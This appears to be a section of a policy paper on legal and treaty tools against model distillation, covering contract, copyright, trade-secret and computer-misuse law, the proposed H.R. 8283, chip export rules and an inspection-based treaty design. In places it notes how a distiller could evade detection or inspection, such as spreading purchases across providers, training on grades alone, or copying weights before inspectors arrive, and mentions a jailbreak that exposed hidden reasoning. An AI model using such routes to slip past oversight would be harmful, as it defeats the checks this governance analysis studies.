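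The provider's cooperation matters almost as much as the weights. In the unauthorised version of the example, an aggrieved provider would willingly supply its logs and watermark key, which allow the strongest tests. In the customer version, the same tests might show that the ministry had trained on answers it had paid for, and the ministry might not dispute this. In the domestic version, the provider could switch the watermark off for the ministry and decline to hand over its logs. Inspectors could still buy answers from the provider's public service and test whether the student had shifted towards them, but without the teacher's reasoning that test missed six students in seven.

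The ministry could also train its student by reinforcement learning on the teacher's grades alone. The student would then have no copied reasoning to predict and no green tokens to favour. None of the published experiments tested a student trained this way.

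## Terms of service and national law as grounds for a claim

Even if the provider's logs and a watermark together show that the ministry trained its student model on the provider's answers, anyone who wants to act on that evidence needs a legal ground. The provider could sue over how the ministry got or used the answers, and the provider state could impose penalties under its own laws. Most of the law discussed here is American because American companies and officials have made most of the complaints.

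Distillation is not illegal in itself. Reuters states this flatly in its review of Chinese documents, and Tiwari, a graduate law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, calls the practice "not obviously illegal". A claim has to rest on something else the distiller did, such as breaking a promise or lying about its identity.

### What the provider's terms forbid

According to Tiwari, the major AI providers' terms of service ban customers from using outputs to train competing systems. Tiwari considers contract the most direct tool available today. A customer who accepts such terms and then trains a competing model on the outputs has breached the contract, and the provider can sue.

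If the clause covers only competing systems, the ministry can argue in its defence that it doesn't compete with the provider, since it sells nothing and may not even admit that its model exists. The provider could reply that the student model competes for at least one customer, because it replaces access the ministry would otherwise have paid for. The result would depend on the clause's exact wording and on the court. A clause against training any other model on the outputs would avoid this dispute, but it would also forbid uses that few providers mind, such as a shop fine-tuning a small model to sort its own emails.

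Terms of service vary across providers and change frequently, Maldonado (2026) notes in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. A ministry that wanted to stay within its contract might therefore be able to compare several providers' terms and buy from the one with the narrowest restrictions.

A contract binds only those who accepted it, which lawyers call privity. If the ministry bought its answers through a proxy reseller, the reseller accepted the provider's terms, but the ministry may have accepted only the reseller's. The provider can sue the reseller, which may be a shell company with no money. A ministry that buys other people's conversations from a data broker may also not have accepted the provider's terms. If the ministry opened accounts under false names, it did accept the terms, but the provider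 has to prove who was behind the names. In the domestic version, there is no breach because the provider agreed to everything.

A successful claim would not help the agency much. The claim belongs to the provider, which can settle or drop it for commercial reasons. A court would most likely award money, and the loss is hard to measure when the customer has already paid for its answers (about $320,000 at the price assumed earlier). The court might also order the ministry to stop using the student model, but it could do little to enforce that order inside a foreign defence ministry.

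### Copyright and trade secrets

Copyright would be a stronger basis than contract because it binds people who never agreed to the terms of service. But American copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in March 2026. Sokhansanj adds that AI-generated text can be protected where a human contributed enough to it. In a distillation campaign, the main human contributor is probably the prompt writer, who works for the distiller.

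The provider has copyright in its software, but the distiller never receives the software. Even if the answers were protected, the provider would have to overcome *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 decision in which a federal trial court found that training a model on legitimately obtained books was fair use, though keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. An AI company that sued over training on its text would be arguing against a rule that protects its own training. A patent claim would be no stronger, since distillation does not by itself copy a patented method, and Sokhansanj notes that the leading laboratories haven't claimed that it does.

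Trade secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, against people who acquire it by improper means. A closed model's weights may well qualify, but an API customer acquires only the model's answers, which the provider sells to anyone with an account.

The best precedent for the provider is *Compulife Software v. Newman*. The defendants hired a hacker to scrape 43 million life insurance quotes from Compulife's public website and built a competing service with them. Although anyone could look up a single quote, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted in 2020 that the database as a whole could be a trade secret, and that using a bot to collect more than a person feasibly could might count as improper means. In 2024 it affirmed that the scraping was improper, adding that conduct can be improper without being unlawful in its own right. Compulife's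 case involved more queries than the 29 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, so scale would not be a problem for the provider.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Compulife had given the public only implied permission to look up quotes, while an API customer has express permission to send queries by software. According to Tiwari, the 2024 court also noted that the defendants could not have scraped the site without copying part of Compulife's copyrighted code, whereas a distiller copies no code. The defendants also took data from a finished database. A model has no stored collection of answers, only weights that produce an answer in response to a query, and the student's weights are different. Tiwari thinks courts would have to extend *Compulife* to cover a paying customer and would prefer a narrow statute from Congress. Sokhansanj regards the case as the outer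 limit of the trade secret argument and doubts that it covers distillation.

Rate limits might strengthen the provider's case, although they detect very little. With a limit of 100 requests a day, the customer knows how much data the provider permits it to collect. A distiller that exceeds the limit by spreading its queries over a thousand accounts can't plausibly claim permission for the total, which brings it closer to the *Compulife* defendants. In the customer version, the ministry pays for a high limit and stays within it, so this argument fails.

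Hidden reasoning gives the provider its best trade secret claim. In July 2026 Sokhansanj wrote that the case would be different if distillers could get complete nonpublic reasoning, but that there was no evidence they could. Anthropic has since explained that customers could make Claude decrypt and print its hidden reasoning by editing a conversation. Encrypting the reasoning is the kind of effort to keep a secret that trade secret law requires. A court would still have to decide whether a model's reasoning about a customer's own chemistry question is the provider's secret. Sokhansanj mentions one recent lawsuit that based a trade secret claim on jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), but the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

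On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" when covert, industrial-scale distillation crossed the line into intellectual property theft. Chinese officials had told their American counterparts that month that they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to such theft. If current American law is the standard, most of the alleged collecting would probably not qualify as theft, so the Chinese officials conceded very little.

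### Computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main American law against hacking. It punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that users go beyond their access only when they enter a part of the system that is closed to them, not when they use permitted access for an improper purpose. An ordinary breach of terms of service therefore doesn't generally violate the act. This reasoning extends to a customer with a valid API key who trains a model on the answers, because the customer was allowed to use the system and only the purpose was forbidden.

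False identities change the analysis. In *United States v. Cuomo*, another federal appeals court upheld convictions of people who had typed other people's credentials into a public state website to extract protected records. Sokhansanj thinks that false accounts, misrepresented credentials and proxy access could similarly bring a distiller under the CFAA, especially if the distiller uses them to return after the provider has cut off its access. This reasoning applies well to the unauthorised version of the ministry's case and to most of the campaigns American companies have described, but it applies poorly to the customer version and does not apply to the domestic version.

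Prosecutors could charge the people who ran the accounts, if they could reach them. The offence would lie in how they gained access, whether or not they kept the answers, so a conviction would give nobody a right to the student model.

### When the customer is a state

The ministry is part of a foreign state, so sovereign immunity, the principle that one state's courts generally don't hear claims against another state, may bar a suit against it, whatever the suit's merits. The provider would probably look for a different defendant, such as the reseller, a front company or a contractor that trained the student model. These might be easier to sue, but they may not have the student model, the ministry's records or much money.

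Breaking a contract is also different from breaking international law. The provider's terms are a contract between a company and its customer under some country's domestic law, and neither the provider state nor the agency is a party to it. A state breaks international law when it breaks an obligation under that law, such as a treaty commitment to other states. A promise to a company about how to use chatbot answers is not such an obligation. Conversely, the ministry in the domestic version keeps every promise it made to the provider but could still violate a treaty that limited the models a state may train.

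### The White House memorandum and H.R. 8283

Governments can act without the provider's permission, and the United States has begun to use or propose several public powers against distillers abroad. The mildest is the White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, known as NSTM-4. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration will share information with American AI companies, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum contains instructions for American officials and imposes no penalties. The next day, according to the same article, the State Department reportedly instructed diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

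Michael Kratsios, who signed the memorandum, acknowledged that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. He was also concerned that distillers could deliberately strip out safeguards, ASIS International reported.

The main bill in Congress is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later, by 43 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' bill-tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill would cost $35 million up to 2031. The details below come from the bill as introduced, and the committee may have changed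 some of them.

The bill would create a category called a "model extraction attack". This means extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation, in order to train or improve another model, in at least one of three ways:

1. by getting round access controls, identity checks or geographic limits;
2. by using fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
3. by breaking terms of use that specifically prohibit using the outputs to train or improve another AI model.

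In the unauthorised version, the ministry would meet the first two tests and probably the third. In the customer version, it used its own name and did not bypass anything, so the result would depend on the provider's terms. If they ban training any other model, the ministry is an attacker. If they ban only competing models, the third test may not apply, and uncertainty about a private contract would make it uncertain how federal law applies. In the domestic version, the provider's consent takes the ministry outside the definition. The bill also requires the model's owner to be American, so it would not help a European or Chinese provider.

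The penalties would apply to an "entity of concern". That includes anyone located in China or Russia, and in other countries under an American arms embargo if the Secretary of State designates them. It also includes "any foreign person or entity" that conducts such an attack, which is probably broad enough to cover a friendly country's ministry based on its conduct alone. The drafters seem to have had companies in mind, though, because the bill has a separate provision for identifying government bodies that gave these entities "material assistance".

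The government could name the ministry as an attacker without examining a student model or establishing that one exists. Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume and coordination, their concentration on particular abilities, or their timing against the development of another model. The ministry publishes no development schedule, but the provider's logs would show the other signs.

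The State Department would have 180 days to identify who had conducted attacks and who had run networks of fraudulent accounts for them. It would publish a list of the attackers. The President could freeze their property in the United States under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the usual legal basis for American sanctions. A committee of officials would also vote on adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled American goods and technology. As introduced, the bill provides for that vote only on attacks that happen after the first assessment is complete, so the campaigns already in the news could lead to public listing and frozen assets but not to a vote under this provision.

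These powers over money and trade could hurt a company like Moonshot, which wants foreign customers and American chips. But a defence ministry may own nothing in the United States and may already be unable to buy controlled chips. No provision would entitle the United States to inspect the student model, test it or have it deleted, and none would give an international agency a role.

### Whether a company's terms should trigger sanctions

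Maldonado supports the bill but objects to its reliance on terms of service. She argues that federal sanctions should not depend on these private contracts, which often forbid conduct that poses little or no security risk. Two foreign companies could each buy a million answers in their own names and train similar models, but if only one company's provider bans this in its terms, only that company counts as an attacker under the bill, though both have the same effect on American security. That provider could also change who counts as an attacker by editing its terms, without a vote in Congress.

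The bill's supporters can point out that it covers only terms that specifically ban training another model, so it would not apply to a customer who breaks an unrelated rule. That answers the concern about trivial breaches but does not resolve the case of the two companies.

Public law also often depends on private permission. Whether a walker is trespassing depends on what the landowner allows, and the landowner can change that without new legislation. This is a good argument for penalising people who gain access under false names, but a weaker one for penalising the ministry as a customer, since the provider let it in and objects only to how it later used the answers. The Supreme Court drew much the same distinction in *Van Buren*. The bill's third test would attach public penalties to conduct that generally falls outside the CFAA under the Court's reading.

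Just Security defends the bill partly because its sanctions are optional. The President "may" freeze assets, and the option to hold back gives the government something to bargain with. Discretion would prevent some unreasonable results, but the public list is mandatory. Under the introduced text, the Secretary of State "shall" maintain and publish it for up to five years, and a listed company could lose customers and banks even if it is never sanctioned.

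Maldonado also worries about the evidence for that list, which she expects to rely on disclosures from AI companies that nobody has independently verified. She wants Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each name. The bill could limit such a summary, because it forbids the State Department to publish a provider's confidential information without the provider's permission. Just Security is more hopeful. It expects regular reports to Congress to produce findings on how each laboratory used distillation, which the public record now lacks. Both could be right if the reports to Congress are detailed and the public list is not.

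Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, proposes sanctions for industrial-scale fraud but not for distillation itself, and believes Washington already has the legal powers it needs. Although he argues for sanctions, he largely accepts Maldonado's point by limiting them to fraud. She would define the offence as intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and Sokhansanj also wants policy to target fraudulent access.

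The narrower definition seems better. It would cover the conduct American companies have complained about most, which involved false accounts and resellers, and it would not let one company's lawyers decide who is subject to sanctions. It would miss a ministry that bought its answers openly, but Congress could address that directly with a public statute making it unlawful to sell such answers to certain foreign governments.

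Maldonado's last criticism is of the American government. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". She cites research finding that commercial models refuse up to 98% of operationally relevant military queries, which gives the military a reason to train models without those refusals. She considers distilling a model that the government has lawfully bought or licensed categorically different from fraud, but wants Congress and the executive to explain the difference publicly. This is the domestic version of the ministry's case, and the bill would not cover it. Tiwari notes that the bills in Congress also do not cover an American company that distils another American company's model.

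### Where the bills and sanctions stand

In August 2026 senators introduced a second bill on distillation, the BLADE Act (Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act), which is also limited to foreign entities. Tiwari reported in November that both it and H.R. 8283 were still in committee. The best chance of passage this year is the annual defence authorisation bill, to which Congress often attaches other measures. Just Security wrote in the spring that H.R. 8283 might be added. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reported on 1 December that lawmakers were circulating possible additions to the defence bill drawn from several bills, including the BLADE Act. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in January will lapse, and their supporters would have to reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

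Two further bills would help providers defend themselves. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would let AI companies share more information about distillation and other threats, according to *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, published by the office of Rep. George Whitesides. Companies have been wary of sharing such information because antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. Whitesides also introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act with Representative Pat Harrigan on 22 October, but it has only reached a House committee. MeriTalk reports that it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and on voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. An agreed definition would be useful beyond NIST because H.R. 8283, CNAS and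 the providers' contracts all use different ones.

The US government can use the Entity List or IEEPA without waiting for Congress. But according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by 15 October it had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and six other Southeast Asian firms. Megaspeed was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, and its listing was unrelated to distillation.

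One reason for the delay may be the burden on American companies. Just Security warns that listing the Chinese laboratories would make American cloud companies and API intermediaries screen their customers more closely. Freezing the laboratories' assets would go further and raise hard questions for American firms whose products run on Chinese open-weight models. A sanction on Moonshot also would not reach other developers that train on its published models.

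### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The strongest measure in force is an export rule about chips. Chinese companies that couldn't import the best American chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against this on 15 November, and it took effect four days later.

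According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the American rule on remote access to GPUs requires anyone supplying advanced chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies anywhere in the world, and to chips already installed if their owner later starts serving such companies. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also covers access through intermediaries, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

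Computing counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so

$$\text{TPP of an H100} \approx 990 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800 \qquad\qquad \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ chips}$$

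The ministry could rent its 16 chips without coming near that number.

It is unclear whether the rule covers API use. The bureau's announcement is about chips and servers and doesn't mention paying for a model's answers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define "remote access", though the term generally means renting capacity in somebody else's data centre. Regulating even such rentals is a change, because the bureau had previously advised that providing computing as a service fell outside its export regulations. But Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that a licence is also required when remote access is used "to train or supply models" for the listed countries' entities. Selling a model's answers through an API could count as supplying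 the model, but the phrase seems more naturally to mean handing over a finished model.

The threshold would make the broad reading matter less. Assume again a teacher with 500 billion active parameters, running on H100s at 40% of peak speed, with queries spread evenly over three months.

| Use of computing | H100s in use | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training the ministry's student | 16 | 2% |
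| Writing the ministry's 32 billion tokens | 10 | 1.4% |
| Writing MiniMax's tokens, at Lambert's highest rate (325 billion) | 105 | 14% |

Real services use their chips less efficiently than this, so the numbers could be several times higher, and MiniMax's traffic might then approach the limit. The threshold also seems to count all of a data centre's covered customers together, so a provider with a lot of business from Chinese-owned companies could exceed it. That would be mostly because of ordinary customers, since the ministry's queries would add very little.

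The law firms also describe the covered customers differently. Morrison Foerster calls them companies and Jones Day calls them entities, so a ministry would fit only Jones Day's description. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may clarify some of these points.

The rule does matter to developers that need thousands of chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to at least a year if it loses all its overseas computing. The United States has this power over a foreign company's plans because American export rules apply to the chips wherever they are.

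The same rule formally removed a more direct basis for a claim, the abandoned January 2025 control on model weights, which was the only American export rule that applied to a foreign-trained model itself.

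## What jurisdiction a treaty could give an international body

The American measures act on chips, accounts and money, and none of them would let anyone test the ministry's student model. A treaty could create a right to test it, because states can agree to almost any kind of inspection, but the treaty would not bind a state that stays out.

### The consent rule

Under article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty can't impose duties on a third state (one that hasn't joined the treaty), or give it rights, unless that state agrees. Article 35 allows an obligation only if the parties intend to create it and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, but international lawyers generally regard the consent rule as customary law that binds every state, including the United States.

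*Article 34*, a chapter in a scholarly commentary on the convention, traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states and adds that it isn't absolute. Under article 38, a treaty's rule can bind outsiders once it has become customary law. That usually takes widespread practice by states that believe the law requires it, and no treaty has a rule on distillation yet, let alone any practice behind it. The UN Security Council could bind states sooner, because they agree to accept its binding decisions when they join the UN. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws keeping weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. But any of the Council's five permanent members, which include the United States and China, could veto a similar resolution on distillation.

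The convention's rules are much stricter for states that do join a treaty. A party can't use its domestic law to excuse breaking the treaty (article 27), so the ministry's government couldn't plead official secrecy. But a state may exclude a clause when it joins, unless the treaty forbids this or the exclusion defeats the treaty's purpose (article 19). Governments would be most tempted to exclude military models, so a treaty meant to cover the ministry should forbid that exclusion.

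A treaty normally doesn't apply to acts completed before it took effect (article 28). The ministry's training run might be over by then, but the student would still exist, so the treaty could still require existing students to be declared. If the drafters left distillation out and added it later, the amendment would normally bind only the parties that accepted it (article 40). The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by letting its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, amend the text for all parties.

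### Authority over answers and over the student

A provider state can regulate the sale of a model's answers because the company is on its territory. If a treaty requires it to do so, the agency has a claim against the provider state whenever that state fails to check customers or report suspicious ones.

The distilling state has authority over the student model, and the agency has only the powers that state has agreed to give it. Agreeing to declare a student model doesn't commit the state to letting inspectors test it, and neither commitment requires the state to delete it. Regulating the sale of a model's answers through an API doesn't give the agency any right over a student model trained on them. Similarly, a state that restricts steel exports has no say over the ships a foreign buyer builds, unless the buyer's government has accepted a condition on their use.

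Under American nuclear cooperation agreements, the buyer's government accepts safeguards on the fuel it receives and on the plutonium it produces by using that fuel. The obligation covering plutonium is a close legal parallel to a claim over a student model, and it depends on a written agreement with the buyer's state.

### What the existing drafts cover

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no provision on distillation, but its definition of a training run includes any fine-tuning. The draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. Runs above 10^22 FLOP need a report and approval. The ministry starts from an existing base model, so the 10^23 limit applies to its run.

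| Version of the ministry's run | Training FLOP | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens, one pass | 9.6 × 10^21 | no oversight |
| Same, but three passes | 2.9 × 10^22 | report and approval |
| 10,000 tokens per exchange, one pass | 4.8 × 10^22 | report and approval |
| 25,000 tokens per exchange (Lambert's highest estimate), one pass | 1.2 × 10^23 | prohibited |

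The ministry's basic run is only 4% below the reporting level. The ministry could stay under that level by training on fewer answers, but it would have to report a more ambitious run. The report must include all the training code and data, which the agency's staff can examine under supervision. The staff would find millions of answers in another model's style and could ask where the answers came from. Larger runs are also limited to techniques on an approved list, so the agency could block larger distillation runs by leaving distillation off the list.

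Below 10^22 FLOP, two passages nearly cover the ministry. The draft restricts research on "training methods specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". But the ministry is using a published method, which is hardly research, and may have chosen it because it was cheap rather than to evade the thresholds. The commentary mentions that parties could, if necessary, ban non-parties from using models through APIs, but doesn't explain how a provider would recognise a non-party's front company among its customers.

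The verification papers concentrate on computing. Scher and Thiergart organise their mechanisms around where chips are, whether known chips are doing a large training run, and whether model evaluations are authentic. Baker and colleagues propose that developers declare how they produced a model or an output, and that inspectors check the declaration. A treaty could require developers to declare any model whose answers went into the training data, though the checks Baker and colleagues propose cover only large-scale computing. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the technical feasibility of eight proposals and deliberately leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Two of the proposals would use financial intelligence, which could trace payments for API access as well as for chips.

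### A design for distilled models

The available parts can be combined into a stronger design with five duties or powers:

1. Each provider state makes its companies verify customers, keep records and report suspected distillation to a national unit. The unit passes serious cases to the agency.
2. Companies include a standard treaty clause in their terms of service. It forbids undeclared distillation and allows the company to share records with the national unit.
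3. Large buyers certify what they will do with the answers. If the buyer is a state body or is located in a non-party state, its government signs the certificate.
4. Each party declares the distilled models that it, or anyone on its territory, has trained, however little computing they took.
5. The agency may request an inspection of a suspected student.

The treaty would need its own definition of a distilled model, which could cover any model whose developer obtained a covered model's outputs, directly or through someone else, and trained on them. Outputs would include grades and generated tasks as well as answers. Text that the developer scraped from the web wouldn't count.

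A minimum volume would exempt small projects from the duty to certify. Suppose the duty starts when a customer buys a billion tokens in a year, counting linked accounts together. The ministry's 32 billion tokens are far above that level. *s1*, by Muennighoff and colleagues, would stay below it even if each of its 59,029 answers had run to 10,000 tokens. But a software company with 100 programmers, each using 100,000 tokens on 250 working days, buys 2.5 billion tokens a year, so the certificate would have to be a short form that such companies can fill in easily.

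Raising the level to 10 billion tokens would spare most of those companies, but the ministry could buy 8 billion from each of four providers without certifying anything. The national unit should receive the totals for large customers from every provider and add them up. That would work within one country, but if the four providers were in different countries, the national units would have to compare their figures.

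The treaty clause wouldn't bind the ministry's state under international law, because it would still be part of a contract with a company. But it would give every provider the same wording, which answers Maldonado's objection that a company's lawyers would decide which customers become offenders.

### Suspicious-transaction reports

Banks already work under a reporting system of this kind. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, issues recommendations against money laundering that over 200 jurisdictions have committed to follow. The recommendations aren't a treaty, so countries carry them out by passing laws that require banks to identify their customers and the real owners of companies, and to keep records for at least five years. A bank that suspects a transaction involves the proceeds of crime must report it promptly to a national financial intelligence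 unit. It may not warn the customer, and the law protects it from liability if it reported in good faith.

The national unit analyses the reports, passes some to the police and exchanges information with units abroad. FATF doesn't see individual transactions. It organises teams of assessors from other countries to judge whether each national system works, and publishes their findings.

This division of work would suit an AI treaty. The agency would check that provider states' systems work, and it would receive only cases that point to an undeclared student model. It wouldn't need to read millions of customers' prompts.

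The main warning from banking is that reporting rules can produce too many reports. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported in 2017 that investigators followed up only about 10% of the reports filed in the EU. Banks file too many because they risk a large fine for missing a criminal and very little for filing a useless report.

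AI providers would have the same incentive to over-report. A classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate would flag about 10,000 of 10 million honest customers. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory. Even if all 20 were used to check one provider's flags, inspectors could check only one in 500. Providers should therefore report groups of linked accounts with a large combined volume, and assessors should criticise them for reporting too much as well as for failing to report.

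Banks also close the accounts of honest customers who are expensive to check, such as charities working in war zones. A provider might similarly drop small firms in poor countries. Because of the ban on warning customers, a rejected customer may never learn why and so can't correct a mistake. An AI treaty could let customers appeal to the national unit, though a distiller could use the appeal to learn how it was detected.

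FATF can put pressure on countries outside its membership without imposing legal obligations on them. It publishes lists of countries with weak systems, and banks elsewhere take more care with customers there. Pakistan, which isn't a FATF member, was on one of these lists from 2018 to 2022 and passed a series of laws to get off it. An agency could publish a similar list of states whose companies are repeatedly found reselling model access to distillers.

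### End-use certificates for chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules and restricts their export to states outside the treaty. Parties may not export Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents, to non-parties. The same ban on Schedule 2 chemicals began three years after the convention took effect, and until then exporters had to obtain certificates. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics. Exporters may send these to non-parties if the recipient state provides an end-use certificate.

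The certificate must state that the recipient will use the chemicals only for permitted purposes and won't transfer them to anyone else. It also lists the types and quantities, the intended uses, and the users' names and addresses. The parties later exempted consumer goods and products containing 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical.

An AI treaty could grade teacher models in the same way. Providers could sell answers from ordinary models freely, require certificates for answers from stronger models, and refuse to sell answers from the most dangerous models to government bodies in countries outside the treaty.

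Certificates would be harder to check for a model's answers than for chemicals. A factory uses up its phosgene, and customs officers can weigh each shipment, but a ministry can copy the answers for an ally and keep its own set, so its promise not to pass them on is nearly impossible to verify. Even for chemicals, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has no general right to inspect a state outside the convention that signed a certificate, so the exporter relies on that state's word.

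A treaty could improve on this by including a promise of inspection in the certificate. Under article 35 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a non-party that signed would have accepted the obligation in writing, provided the treaty was drafted to allow this. The signer would need authority to bind the state. Under article 8, an unauthorised person's act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it, so a purchasing officer's signature might not bind it. Article 37 would normally prevent the state from cancelling the obligation on its own after it had collected the answers.

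The convention also bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, listed or not, and uses its lists mainly to decide what to declare and inspect. An AI treaty could similarly ban models with certain dangerous abilities, however developers made them, and use FLOP and distillation only to decide where inspectors look. The ministry's student model would then be illegal if it had those abilities, even if its training run was too small to report.

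### Which parts work in which case

| Part of the design | Both states are parties | Distilling state is a non-party | Provider state is a non-party | Same state, company cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's reports | required | required | voluntary | go to the state that trained the student |
| Clause in the terms | binds the customer | binds the customer | not required | company has no wish to enforce it |
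| End-use certificate | required | useful only if the state signs | not required | state would be certifying to itself |
| Declaration of the student | required | not required | required | required |
| Inspection | on request | only if the state agreed to it | on request | on request |

#### Both states are parties

Suppose a ministry distills a model through a provider's API, and its state has promised by treaty to declare distilled models. The state breaks the treaty if it keeps the new model secret, even if the provider doesn't object and the ministry paid for every answer. The international agency's claim to jurisdiction comes from that promise, so it doesn't depend on who, if anyone, owned the original model.

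Suppose the provider reports a thousand linked accounts that together requested 5 million worked chemistry solutions. The national unit finds no certificate and passes the case to the agency, which asks the ministry's state for an explanation. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the state must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the answer is unconvincing, the agency can seek a challenge inspection, and the suspected site must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision.

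Inspectors under the draft could arrive in time to catch a room full of chips, but too late to catch a model. A student model with 50 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 100 gigabytes. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes, and deleting the original takes less. The draft allows officials to search people and vehicles leaving the site, but this doesn't stop a file from leaving over a network. Inspectors should therefore also ask for purchase records and the stored answers, and interview staff, because this evidence is harder to remove without leaving gaps.

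The procedure for approving inspections matters at least as much. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Even so, no state had requested one by 2025. The draft requires consensus in its Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own defence ministry. It also gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sites that are sensitive for national security, which would surely include a defence ministry's computers.

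Even if the agency establishes a violation, it can't take the student model by force. In 2021 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights after finding that it had used chemical weapons. The parties to an AI treaty could do the same, but a more useful penalty would be for every party to stop its providers from selling model answers to the offending state.

#### The distilling state is a non-party

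Here the ministry's state hasn't promised to declare anything. The agency has a claim against the provider state only if that state failed to meet its obligations. A sensible treaty would require reasonable checks rather than perfect results, so a provider state that enforced the rules wouldn't be in breach just because a clever reseller evaded them.

If the ministry asks to buy answers openly, the provider can demand a certificate. A signed certificate with an inspection clause gives the agency a claim over the student model even though the ministry's state never joined the treaty. This is the best result the design can achieve with non-members. The ministry can refuse to sign and look for another supplier. If it buys through a reseller under a false name, it never sees the certificate, and its state has made no commitment.

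The agency gains some authority if the ministry trains the student on rented chips in a party's territory. Under article 29, a treaty normally applies to a party's whole territory, so the host state must follow the rules there. A treaty that required parties to declare distilled models would cover the training run, whoever rented the chips. The agency would not gain this authority if the ministry used its own 16 chips at home.

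The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let parties sabotage or destroy the AI hardware of any state, whether or not it is a party, as a last resort if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence. The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, so it doesn't depend on the target's consent. Parties promise not to treat such an attack as a provocation, but a non-party could call it an act of war. A small student model that is weaker than an existing commercial model would be a very poor justification for an attack, which would also leave any copies of its weights stored elsewhere untouched.

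#### The provider state is a non-party

If a ministry in a member state distills a model from outside the treaty, the state must still declare the student. But the teacher's provider doesn't have to report to anybody, so the agency has no declaration of the teacher. If the treaty defined a distilled model as one trained on the outputs of a *declared* model, the ministry could avoid the rule by choosing a teacher from outside the treaty. The definition should therefore include any teacher strong enough to be covered, wherever it is. The agency could publish a list of these models so that developers don't have to guess how much computing a foreign company used.

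Inspectors couldn't use the best tests for identifying the teacher model without the provider's logs, but an aggrieved provider might volunteer them. Article 36 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows a treaty to give rights to states that aren't parties to it, and to attach conditions to those rights. The law presumes that these states agree unless they indicate otherwise. A treaty could let a non-party state bring a complaint to the agency if it supplied logs and accepted the confidentiality rules. That might attract states that want protection for their companies but aren't ready to accept inspectors.

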